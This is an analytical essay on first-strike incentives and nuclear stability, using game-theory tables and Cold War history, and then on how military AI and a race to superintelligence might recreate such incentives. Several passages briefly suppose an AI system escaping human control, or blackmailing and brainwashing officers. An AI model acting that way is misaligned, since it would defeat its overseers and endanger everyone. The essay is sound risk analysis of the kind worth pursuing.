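The second and third cases in the table differ only in the gain *b*, but they lead to different games. Suppose that when both sides strike, each has an even chance of landing the first blow. In the fear-only case, each side then loses 52.5 on average, halfway between the 5 it loses if its strike succeeds and the 100 it loses as the victim. A's result comes first in each cell.

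| Fear only (*b* = 0) | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| **A strikes** | −5, −100 | −52.5, −52.5 |

In this game, called the assurance game, A does better by waiting if B waits and by striking if B strikes. In the next table, the side whose strike lands first also gains 10.

| Fear and gain (*b* = 10) | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, 5 |
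| **A strikes** | 5, −100 | −47.5, −47.5 |

Now A and B each do better by striking, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer mutual peace to mutual attack, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If A is convinced that B will wait, A's advantage from striking falls from 52.5 to 5 but does not disappear. If only A expected a gain, B would still have to strike in self-defence.

Reassurance can therefore prevent a war driven only by fear. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon finds it far-fetched that two governments would fail to avoid war by talking to each other if coordination were their only problem. Schelling likewise thought that the householder and the burglar could agree not to shoot if they could check each other's understanding. But a government that had already decided to strike would also promise peace, because its attack would go better against an unsuspecting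 rival, so promises alone may not be enough when one mistake can destroy a country.

Physical measures are more convincing. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a state may benefit from improving its rival's warning system or visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

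When governments are also tempted by gain, something has to make attacking less rewarding. In the example, any measure that lowers the payoff from striking by more than 5 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which reassurance can work. Secure retaliation lowers the payoff by much more than that, and it is useful even when nobody can tell whether a rival is frightened or greedy.

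### Bargains that neither side can trust

Bostrom's example of gain is an economic windfall from conquest. Gain can also come from an ordinary dispute, because the winner of a war gets whatever the two sides were arguing about. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a division of the prize that both would prefer to war. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division, even when they understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

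One reason to strike first is that the first attacker may be more likely to win. Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the first attacker has a 70 per cent chance of winning, attacking first is worth 60 on average. Each side will then keep to a peaceful division only if it gets at least 60, which is impossible with only 100 to divide. Both would prefer an even split, worth 50 to each, to a war that both began at once, worth only 40 to each, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. If the first attacker's chance of winning were only 55 per cent, attacking first would be worth 45, and any division that gave each side between 45 and 55 would hold. In general, no division is safe when the advantage of attacking first is worth more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

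The problem arises only when attacking improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking only reduces a state's own costs, the range of workable bargains shrinks but does not disappear. Fearon argues that if new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, the states that care most about survival may even become more cautious.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not conclude that war would come no matter how they settled their disputes. They had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. Military pressure to move first became a concern only late in the crisis, and leaders weighed it against the political damage of appearing to be the aggressor. Jervis gives that pressure more weight, but both see it as one cause among several.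 The 1914 case is evidence that a sizeable first-strike advantage does not always lead to war, but it is weaker evidence about Bostrom's scenario, because no army in 1914 could hope to destroy its enemy in one blow.

A pre-emptive attack of this kind forestalls a strike that the attacker expects very soon, whereas a preventive attack responds to a rival's growing strength. Suppose B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 30 per cent chance once A has finished rearming. The territory is again worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 60 to B and 20 to A, so both would prefer a permanent division that gave B 65 and A 35. But once A has rearmed, war will be worth only 20 to B, so A will be able to demand the remaining 80. A cannot credibly promise not to use that leverage, so B attacks before A finishes rearming.

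A declining state can have reason to strike first even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept". In the threshold model, a worsening peace has the same effect as a gain from striking. If a state would lose 6 in later concessions by waiting and 5 by striking safely, it does better to strike, and convincing it that its rival will never attack would not change that.

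Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than pre-emptive ones, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and no Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been enforceable. But at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the fear was probably not the only cause of the war, though it made them more willing to risk one.

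*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that the two motives for striking first have the same structure. A state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. This shifts power towards the rival, as rearmament does, but much faster. In both cases, war can result when the shift is larger than the benefit of avoiding a fight.

A rising state can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected it to let them make gains of their own, and sometimes it did. This can work for land, which a state can hand over and its rivals can see. It is much harder when the new strength comes from something a state cannot transfer or could easily rebuild in secret.

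## Did nuclear states strike when they could, and could AI revive the temptation?

For most of the two decades after 1945, the United States had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union but never used it to attack. This restraint is the most direct historical evidence about safe first strikes, because Bostrom based that scenario on a modified Cold War. It shows that governments do not always attack when they have a military advantage. It is harder to judge whether they would hold back if they believed a strike was safe, because American leaders never had much confidence that a strike would work.

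### How retaliation became secure

In the 1950s both superpowers relied mainly on bombers, and a surprise attack could have caught many of them on the ground. Bostrom notes that American war plans then were much readier for a pre-emptive attack in a crisis than later plans. The United States ended its airborne alert in 1968, after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland. Missile submarines, which the US Navy first sent on patrol in 1960, could stay hidden for weeks without flying bombs over anyone's territory.

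Silos protected land-based missiles from anything but a close hit, and few missiles of the early 1960s were accurate enough to score one. Missiles in silos became destabilizing when missiles grew more accurate and, from 1970, began to carry several warheads each. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, A can destroy only 50 of B's missiles by firing all of its own, which leaves B with 50 and A with none. With ten warheads per missile, A can destroy all 100 of B's missiles using 20 of its own and keep 80 in reserve. B can do the same to A, so whichever side fires first can disarm the other.

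Mobile launchers avoid this problem because an attacker does not know where to aim. But by the time the Soviet Union put intercontinental missiles on the road, both sides had enormous arsenals, which peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

Governments also had to protect the leaders and radios needed to order retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built for this purpose. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. A system like this reduces the benefit of killing a rival's leaders in a surprise attack, but it also makes a sensor error more dangerous.

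Even the submarines may have been less secure than strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. The commander felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. If this is accurate, the United States partly achieved one of the changes Bostrom imagines, a technology for tracking submarines. The Soviet Union could still have fired its land-based missiles on warning, so losing its submarines would not have left it defenceless. The episode is evidence that a state can lose part of its protection without war following, and that outsiders, and sometimes governments, can be wrong about how secure retaliation is.

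### The American advantage

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study on the US Defense Department's website, concludes that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing. In *Striking First*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) gives them somewhat more importance. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson all promoted an attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and officials studied the idea early in Eisenhower's presidency. In the 1960s, some officials also weighed destroying China's developing nuclear facilities. Betts writes that such proposals "never got very far", though people not far below the top of the government considered them seriously.

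The American nuclear monopoly is a poor test of the safe first strike, because an attack would have been dangerous even without the risk of nuclear retaliation. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of Western Europe. American leaders also had no reason to fear that the Soviet Union would disarm them first, so they were tempted to strike to prevent a future threat rather than to forestall an imminent attack.

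The Berlin crisis of 1961 came closer to Bostrom's scenario. That September, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, drew up a plan for a small number of bombers to make a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Intelligence was beginning to show that the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than Americans had feared. Kaysen thought the attack had a fair chance of destroying most of the forces that could reach the United States. But a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and shorter-range Soviet missiles and bombers could still have struck Western Europe. President Kennedy never ordered the attack.

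### Why did the United States hold back?

Uncertainty about success fits the Berlin case well. No general could promise to find every Soviet weapon, and a plan that worked almost perfectly could still have left several American cities destroyed. Leaders were also unsure that war was coming. Betts points out that starting a war brings certain harm, whereas an eventual enemy attack is never certain. A threat may also fade with time, and a government that strikes early never learns whether it could have waited. Stalin died in 1953, within a few years of the calls to attack the Soviet Union, and President Nixon's secret diplomacy turned China from a feared enemy into a tacit ally in the early 1970s.

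*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that moral restraint was probably more important, and names a strong American aversion to starting wars as the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers a related explanation, that a "nuclear taboo" gradually made using nuclear weapons seem unacceptable whatever their military value. The best evidence for it comes from Korea and Vietnam, where the United States fought opponents without nuclear weapons and still did not use its own. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint less fully, although American leaders did worry about how the Soviet Union and China would respond.

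Moral restraint may be less likely to prevent a pre-emptive strike than a war of aggression. Betts observes that almost all governments that go to war believe they are acting defensively. A leader who would never attack for gain might still strike first if convinced that millions of citizens would otherwise die within hours. The United States was not in that position in Korea or Vietnam, so its restraint there is weak evidence of how it would have acted in such a crisis.

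Domestic politics may also have helped prevent a strike. Betts knows of no case in which international law stopped a government that had decided it needed a war, but American presidents usually respect domestic law, if only because Congress can remove them. A surprise nuclear attack is hard to reconcile with public debate about whether to go to war. If these constraints were decisive, they offer no reassurance about a dictatorship, and no one knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year nuclear monopoly.

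These explanations make different predictions about a strike that really was safe. Restraint based on doubts about success would weaken as those doubts faded, whereas a moral norm could survive. We cannot tell from the Cold War which mattered most, because all of them were reasons to wait. The main evidence also comes from one country, so it is a weak basis for predicting how nine nuclear-armed states would behave.

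### How rare are pre-emptive wars?

Conventional wars provide a longer record. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars between states since 1816 that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. Betts reports that Reiter found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. The other wars had different main causes, including fear of a rival's long-term growth.

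Even these three are open to dispute. China feared American forces would move against it once they reached its border with Korea, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. A RAND monograph from 2006, also called *Striking First*, describes the Six-Day War as arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the previous century. The First World War had preventive causes as well as pre-emptive ones.

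A different count makes striking first look much more common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a paper hosted by the University of Notre Dame, gives a best estimate that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. The share ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules, and it was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. If only three of the 23 were pre-emptive, as in Reiter's count, about 20 were preventive. This subtraction is rough because the two counts use different rules, but it fits Fearon's judgement that preventive motives have mattered more.

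Reiter's result is strong evidence against the view that mutual fear often leads to war without other causes. It is weaker evidence about how governments respond to a very large first-strike advantage, since pre-emptive wars could be rare because governments resist the temptation or because the temptation is seldom strong. Reiter counted wars, but distinguishing these explanations requires counting the crises in which a state could have gained enormously by attacking first, including those in which it held back.

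The Six-Day War is worrying because the temptation to strike first was strong and Israel acted on it. Israel's pre-war borders left it vulnerable to an Arab offensive. It needed all its reservists to match Arab numbers, but could not keep them away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. Its surprise attack destroyed much of the opposing air forces, and it then won quickly. One case cannot establish a rule, but here an ordinary government chose to strike first when waiting looked dangerous and a first strike looked very effective.

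Schelling's spiral, in which each side fears the other's fear, seems even rarer than pre-emption in general. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that history shows it "almost never happens", and suggest that states seldom see themselves as threats and so do not expect others to fear them. Ronald Reagan, for example, later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. A government that does not notice its rival's fear has no reason to pre-empt an attack made out of fear, but it may also keep doing the things that frighten the rival.

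### How close did the superpowers come to war?

The absence of nuclear war could reflect strong incentives for peace or good luck. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by the political scientist Carl Lundgren, based on a data set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. Spread evenly over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the end of the Soviet Union, a 50 per cent chance of war corresponds to about 1.6 per cent a year. Kennedy later put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If the higher figure is right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 42 years at 1.6 per cent a year.

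In one of the best-known near misses, in 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Estimating the risk from an event like this requires guessing how likely Petrov was to report an attack instead, and how likely Soviet leaders then were to order a launch before the error became clear. The risk of war was 25 per cent if each chance was 50 per cent, but only 1 per cent if each was 10 per cent. There are no records of nuclear wars to check such guesses against. Kennedy's odds are also a personal judgement, although few people were better placed to make one.

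The international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe that the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so obvious that leaders become cautious, and that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter them. Mueller thinks that after two world wars the leaders of the major powers did not want a third, and would probably have avoided one even without nuclear weapons. On this view, many people still had the opportunity and the motive to stop a near miss from becoming a war.

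The peaceful outcome supports Waltz and Mueller only slightly. Avoiding war was 95 per cent likely if the total risk was 5 per cent, and 50 per cent likely if the risk was 50 per cent. The absence of war should therefore shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.9. Someone who began by thinking the higher estimate much more plausible should still think so.

Waltz argues that fear of retaliation kept the peace. If he is right, a technology that made a first strike safe by making retaliation impossible would remove the main protection against war. Mueller argues that leaders simply did not want a major war, in which case much of the protection would remain.

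Not all near misses are evidence for a Type-2a vulnerability. Petrov faced a false alarm from a faulty sensor, and nobody in Moscow had decided that the Soviet Union would gain by attacking. Such incidents are indirectly connected to the vulnerability, because fear of a disarming strike leads governments to build fast warning systems and keep missiles ready to launch, which makes false alarms more dangerous. Even if Lundgren's estimate is correct, it would show that the nuclear rivalry was dangerous, but not that ordinary leaders had good reason to start a war.

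### Could a strike become safe again?

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, define strategic stability as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. They believe new technologies have put this stability in question. This concern predates current AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that improvements in computing were weakening the two main ways of protecting nuclear forces, hardening and concealment. More accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find hidden weapons. Bostrom cites their work as a sign that parts of the safe first strike scenario might be coming true, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

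AI could strengthen both trends by combining data from many sensors to locate submarines and mobile launchers. It might also help build missile defences that could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list these uses among the ways analysts fear AI could neutralize a nuclear deterrent.

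In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. The state would need either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and Fearon thinks a determined opponent could defeat both. The argument is meant to cover superintelligence as well as present systems.

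A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If a rival has 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent, and on average two survive. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent. Real failures would often share a cause, such as a software fault, so the attacker would struggle to know whether any such figure was right.

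The defender can also make its weapons harder to find by building decoys or by moving the weapons at random, which an AI cannot predict. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. The RAND analyst Edward Geist argues that combining enough sensor data to find every weapon may be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer. But an attacker may not need an exact solution, because a good approximation could be enough to make a strike look attractive.

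An AI might also use cyberattacks to disable the systems through which leaders order a launch, and bombers and missiles could then destroy the weapons. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. No amount of computing power can break such codes if they are as long as the message, used only once and never stolen. Fearon offers no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail officers and leaders, but remarks that nuclear weapons might not be among the five most serious problems in such a world.

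A perfect missile defence looks even harder to achieve. Attackers can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons other than missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A state that lost confidence in its missiles might also smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance.

Some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands or go off by accident, and its discovery might start the war it was meant to deter. Missiles that need no further instructions after launch are safe from interference but cannot be recalled. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could be expensive and create new dangers. AI could therefore make nuclear rivalry more dangerous even if it does not make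 a first strike safe.

### How much protection is enough?

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike against "well-postured" nuclear forces. North Korea is evidence that even a modest ability to retaliate can do much to deter a stronger state. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up.

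In the threshold model, however, an imperfect strike can be worthwhile if the attacker expects to suffer much less harm than it would by being struck first. Suppose a government expects two enemy warheads to survive if it attacks first and 200 to arrive if the enemy does. Two warheads could kill more people than any American leader was willing to risk in 1961, but a government that was almost sure the 200 were coming might accept the two. If Fearon is right, a calm decision to attack is very unlikely, but the argument is less reassuring about a crisis in which each side already expects the other to strike.

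Fearon largely accepts this distinction. In Fearon's view, a leader who believed that first-strike prospects had improved would probably still not launch a premeditated attack, because few political gains would be worth the risk. Mutual fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war is the more likely danger, and the remedy is to make retaliation more robust.

That remedy can take years, because hiding places, submarines and secure communications are slow to build. A sudden advance in AI could therefore expose weapons before their owner has moved them. Fearon replies that the attacker would face delays too, since it would need to manufacture new equipment and train people to use it. This seems right for physical weapons. But software that extracts more information from existing sensors could spread through an army much faster, and the defender might not know it existed.

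The danger also depends on which states are involved. The United States and Russia have large, varied arsenals and can afford to protect them. A small nuclear power may have only a few dozen weapons and little money for decoys or quiet submarines, so a strong rival is more likely to be tempted to attack it. Such an attack would be horrific, but destroying North Korea, for instance, would not devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense unless the war also did enormous harm elsewhere, because the country has well under 1 per cent of the world's population.

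### Why a mistaken belief could be enough

Governments act on what they think a strike would achieve. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if it were struck first, 5 if its own strike succeeded and 95 if its strike failed. With a 40 per cent chance of success, a strike has an expected loss of 59, so striking is better than waiting only when the chance of being attacked is above 59 per cent. Now suppose that an AI system wrongly estimates the chance of success at 95 per cent. The expected loss appears to fall to 9.5, and a government that sees a 20 per cent chance of attack decides to strike. The true chance of success is still 40 per cent, so the government has a 60 per cent chance of suffering massive retaliation.

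Governments could not learn from experience to avoid this mistake, because a disarming strike can happen only once. Fearon notes that AI might improve military forecasts, but that it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or highly misleading. Cautious leaders might respond by distrusting every forecast. Horowitz expects trust to vary over time. During the hype around a new technology, users often overestimate it and check its results less carefully, and later they often trust it too little. A government that decided during the hype could believe it had a capability that it lacked.

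The intended victim can also be mistaken. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller (not the John Mueller discussed above) argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government that wrongly believes its rival can find all its submarines has reason to fear an attack that the rival may know is impossible.

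Such a government would not necessarily attack. Its rival could still retaliate, so striking first would be close to suicidal unless war seemed almost certain. It would be more likely to keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, or to let a machine decide whether to launch. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

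Automation would then make a mistaken launch more likely, giving the stronger side a real reason for fear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) identifies misinterpretation and shorter decision times as important ways AI threatens stability. An AI model may produce a warning without showing the reasons for it, and officials with only minutes to respond may be unable to check. In 1983 Petrov treated the computer's warning as an error, but an officer who had learned to trust a usually accurate system might not have done so.

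There is still little evidence for these effects. Horowitz thinks it is too early to assess them empirically, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. AI could also reduce nuclear risk by detecting false alarms, or by giving governments more reason to believe that no attack is under way. Its effect on that risk will depend on how states use it and how secure they already feel.

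If a government attacked because it wrongly believed a first strike was safe, the result would probably be worse for the world than a successful strike. A successful strike, even between great powers, might not reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. A failed strike would be more likely to reach it, because the victim's surviving weapons would hit the attacker and perhaps its allies, and the additional burning cities would increase the risk of nuclear winter.

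## Does the race to superintelligence have this structure?

A race to build superintelligence could endanger civilization even if no state used AI to attack another. Bostrom raises the possibility in a footnote to Castle Bravissimo, the scenario in which the Manhattan Project's leaders risk igniting the atmosphere because they fear a German bomb. In unfavourable circumstances, competition could force a leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. He suggests this would be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability.

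The race fits Type-2a rather than Type-0 because the developer in the footnote knows about the danger and would presumably wait if its rivals did. It differs from a safe first strike, however, because an AI that escaped human control would threaten the state that built it as well as that state's rivals, so it is less obvious why anyone would take the risk. Researchers have built several models of when taking it would be rational, with conflicting results.

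### Cutting corners to finish first

Bostrom's footnote cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger *m* is, the more capability matters compared with reducing safety.

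Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*m*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

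*s* = *m*/(*en*)

if that is below 1, and complete safety otherwise. The table shows the risk of disaster when *m* is 1, including cases in which the teams know more.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

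A team with an enmity of 0.5 values a rival's success halfway between a disaster and its own success, so the two need not be friendly. Two such teams take every precaution if neither knows its own capability or the other's.

Knowledge increases the risk in every row. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts its safety. If everyone's capability is public, the runner-up can see how far it would have to cut its safety to overtake the leader. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens when *s* equals the lead divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

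In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams knew almost nothing about where they stood, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores for their new models, so they probably know much more.

The teams would do better by cooperating, which is how Bostrom distinguishes Type-2a from Type-0. If two teams with *e* at 1 both took every precaution, each would get 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 in the equilibrium without information. But complete safety is not stable, because a team that alone reduced its safety from 1 to 0.8 would raise its chance of finishing first from 50 to 68 per cent and its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.54.

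Adding teams usually increases the risk, but reduces it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *m* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

Nobody has measured *m* or *e*, so these percentages are illustrations, and they are sensitive to both values. Doubling *m* to 2 would eliminate the 50 per cent risk in the table's first row. The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI whatever the teams decide, and that any team can make it completely safe by accepting a lower score.

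### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a race between two states. They are competing to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can. The leader, the state that launches first, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* its AI is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the other state, the follower, gets a fraction *S*. Otherwise the AI ruins both states, and each loses *D*. Their average payoffs are:

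Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for leading and following, so it doesn't affect which is better for a state. If *I* is 1, *S* is 0, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 10, leading is better than following whenever the prize is worth more than 2. But leading has a positive value only when the prize is worth more than 12, because the leader also faces an expected loss of 5 from ruin.

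Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Within it, a state launches to avoid coming second, even though it expects a net loss. The region is 10 wide here, the difference between the two thresholds. If *D* rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 102 while the first stays at 2. According to Tan, a worse catastrophe therefore fails to deter the race and widens the range of prizes for which states take a losing gamble.

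For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could do so by guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45 per cent would raise both thresholds to 22 and close the region. Governments could also penalize unsafe launches, but a penalty large enough to close the region would have to be twice *D*. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin, though a smaller penalty would still narrow the region.

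In Bostrom's footnote, the rival is also less careful than the leading developer. Tan models this with a "saviour premium", the extra benefit that a state sees in launching first because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If a state thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, the premium is 1. This offsets the whole downside of launching, so the first threshold falls from 2 to 0. The state would then launch even a worthless AI to keep its rival from launching its own. The size of the catastrophe does matter here, because a larger *D* strengthens the case for launching.

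Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has presented his company's work as a safeguard against worse developers. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company also has commercial reasons to call itself responsible. But if the leaders are sincere, at least some of them must be wrong, since they cannot all be the most careful.

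### What if neither side launches?

At a prize value of 5, Tan's leader gets −3.5 and the follower gets −5, so leading is better than following. But if neither state launches, both get 0. The next table adds this outcome and gives each state an even chance of being first if both try to launch. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prize worth 5 | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3.5 |
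| **A launches** | −3.5, −5 | −4.25, −4.25 |

This is an assurance game, so Tan's conclusion that states will launch depends on an assumption about the rival. Tan explicitly assumes that the race has already begun and that a state takes its rival's acceleration as given.

The threshold model used earlier for first strikes shows how confident a state would have to be that its rival will launch before launching first becomes the better choice. If the rival launches with probability *p*, the expected loss is 5*p* from waiting and 3.5 from launching first, so launching first is better when *p* is above 70 per cent. If *D* is 100, the expected losses are 50*p* and 48.5, and *p* must be above 97 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore gives a state a stronger reason to wait, unless it is certain that its rival will launch.

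With *D* back at 10, the same payoffs produce different games as the prize grows:

| Value of the prize | What each state prefers |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | To wait, whatever the rival does |
| 2 to 12 | To wait if the rival waits, and to launch if the rival launches (assurance game) |
| 12 to 22 | To launch whatever the rival does, though both would be better off waiting (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Above 22 | To launch, and on average both gain |

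The suicide region is exactly the range in which the states play an assurance game. When a larger *D* widens it, some prisoner's dilemmas become assurance games. At a prize value of 15, for example, the states face a prisoner's dilemma if *D* is 10 and an assurance game if *D* is 20. Tan treats the widening as bad because it makes more launches irrational for the world. It also widens the range of prize values at which each state would wait if it were sure the other would too.

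Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger catastrophe does deter attack. Part of the contrast is real, because a state that loses the AI race may have no equivalent of nuclear retaliation. But Tan also assigns waiting a payoff of about zero in the nuclear case, which assumes that the rival will not attack. In the AI case, the state that waits suffers because its rival launches. Some of the difference between the two results therefore comes from different assumptions about what the rival will do.

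Tan's assumption can reasonably be defended, because mutual waiting only works if it lasts, and the prize may grow until launching is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that expects this may decide to move early. But Tan also assumes that more research time raises the chance of safety. If waiting raised that chance from 50 to 90 per cent, launching would have a positive value for any prize above about 2.2, instead of 12. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if the race resumed afterwards.

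### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar dividing line with a simpler model, written for RAND. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below 50 per cent. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

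(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, of the same kind as the assurance game, when *c* is larger.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20 per cent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 2.4. If *c* is 2, it accelerates whatever its rival does. If *c* is 3, it prefers the normal pace as long as its rival keeps to it. But if the rival accelerates, both countries bear *c* anyway, so it should accelerate too, however large *c* is. RAND's model thus implies the same response as Tan's to a rival that is certain to race, but it treats the rival's choice as open.

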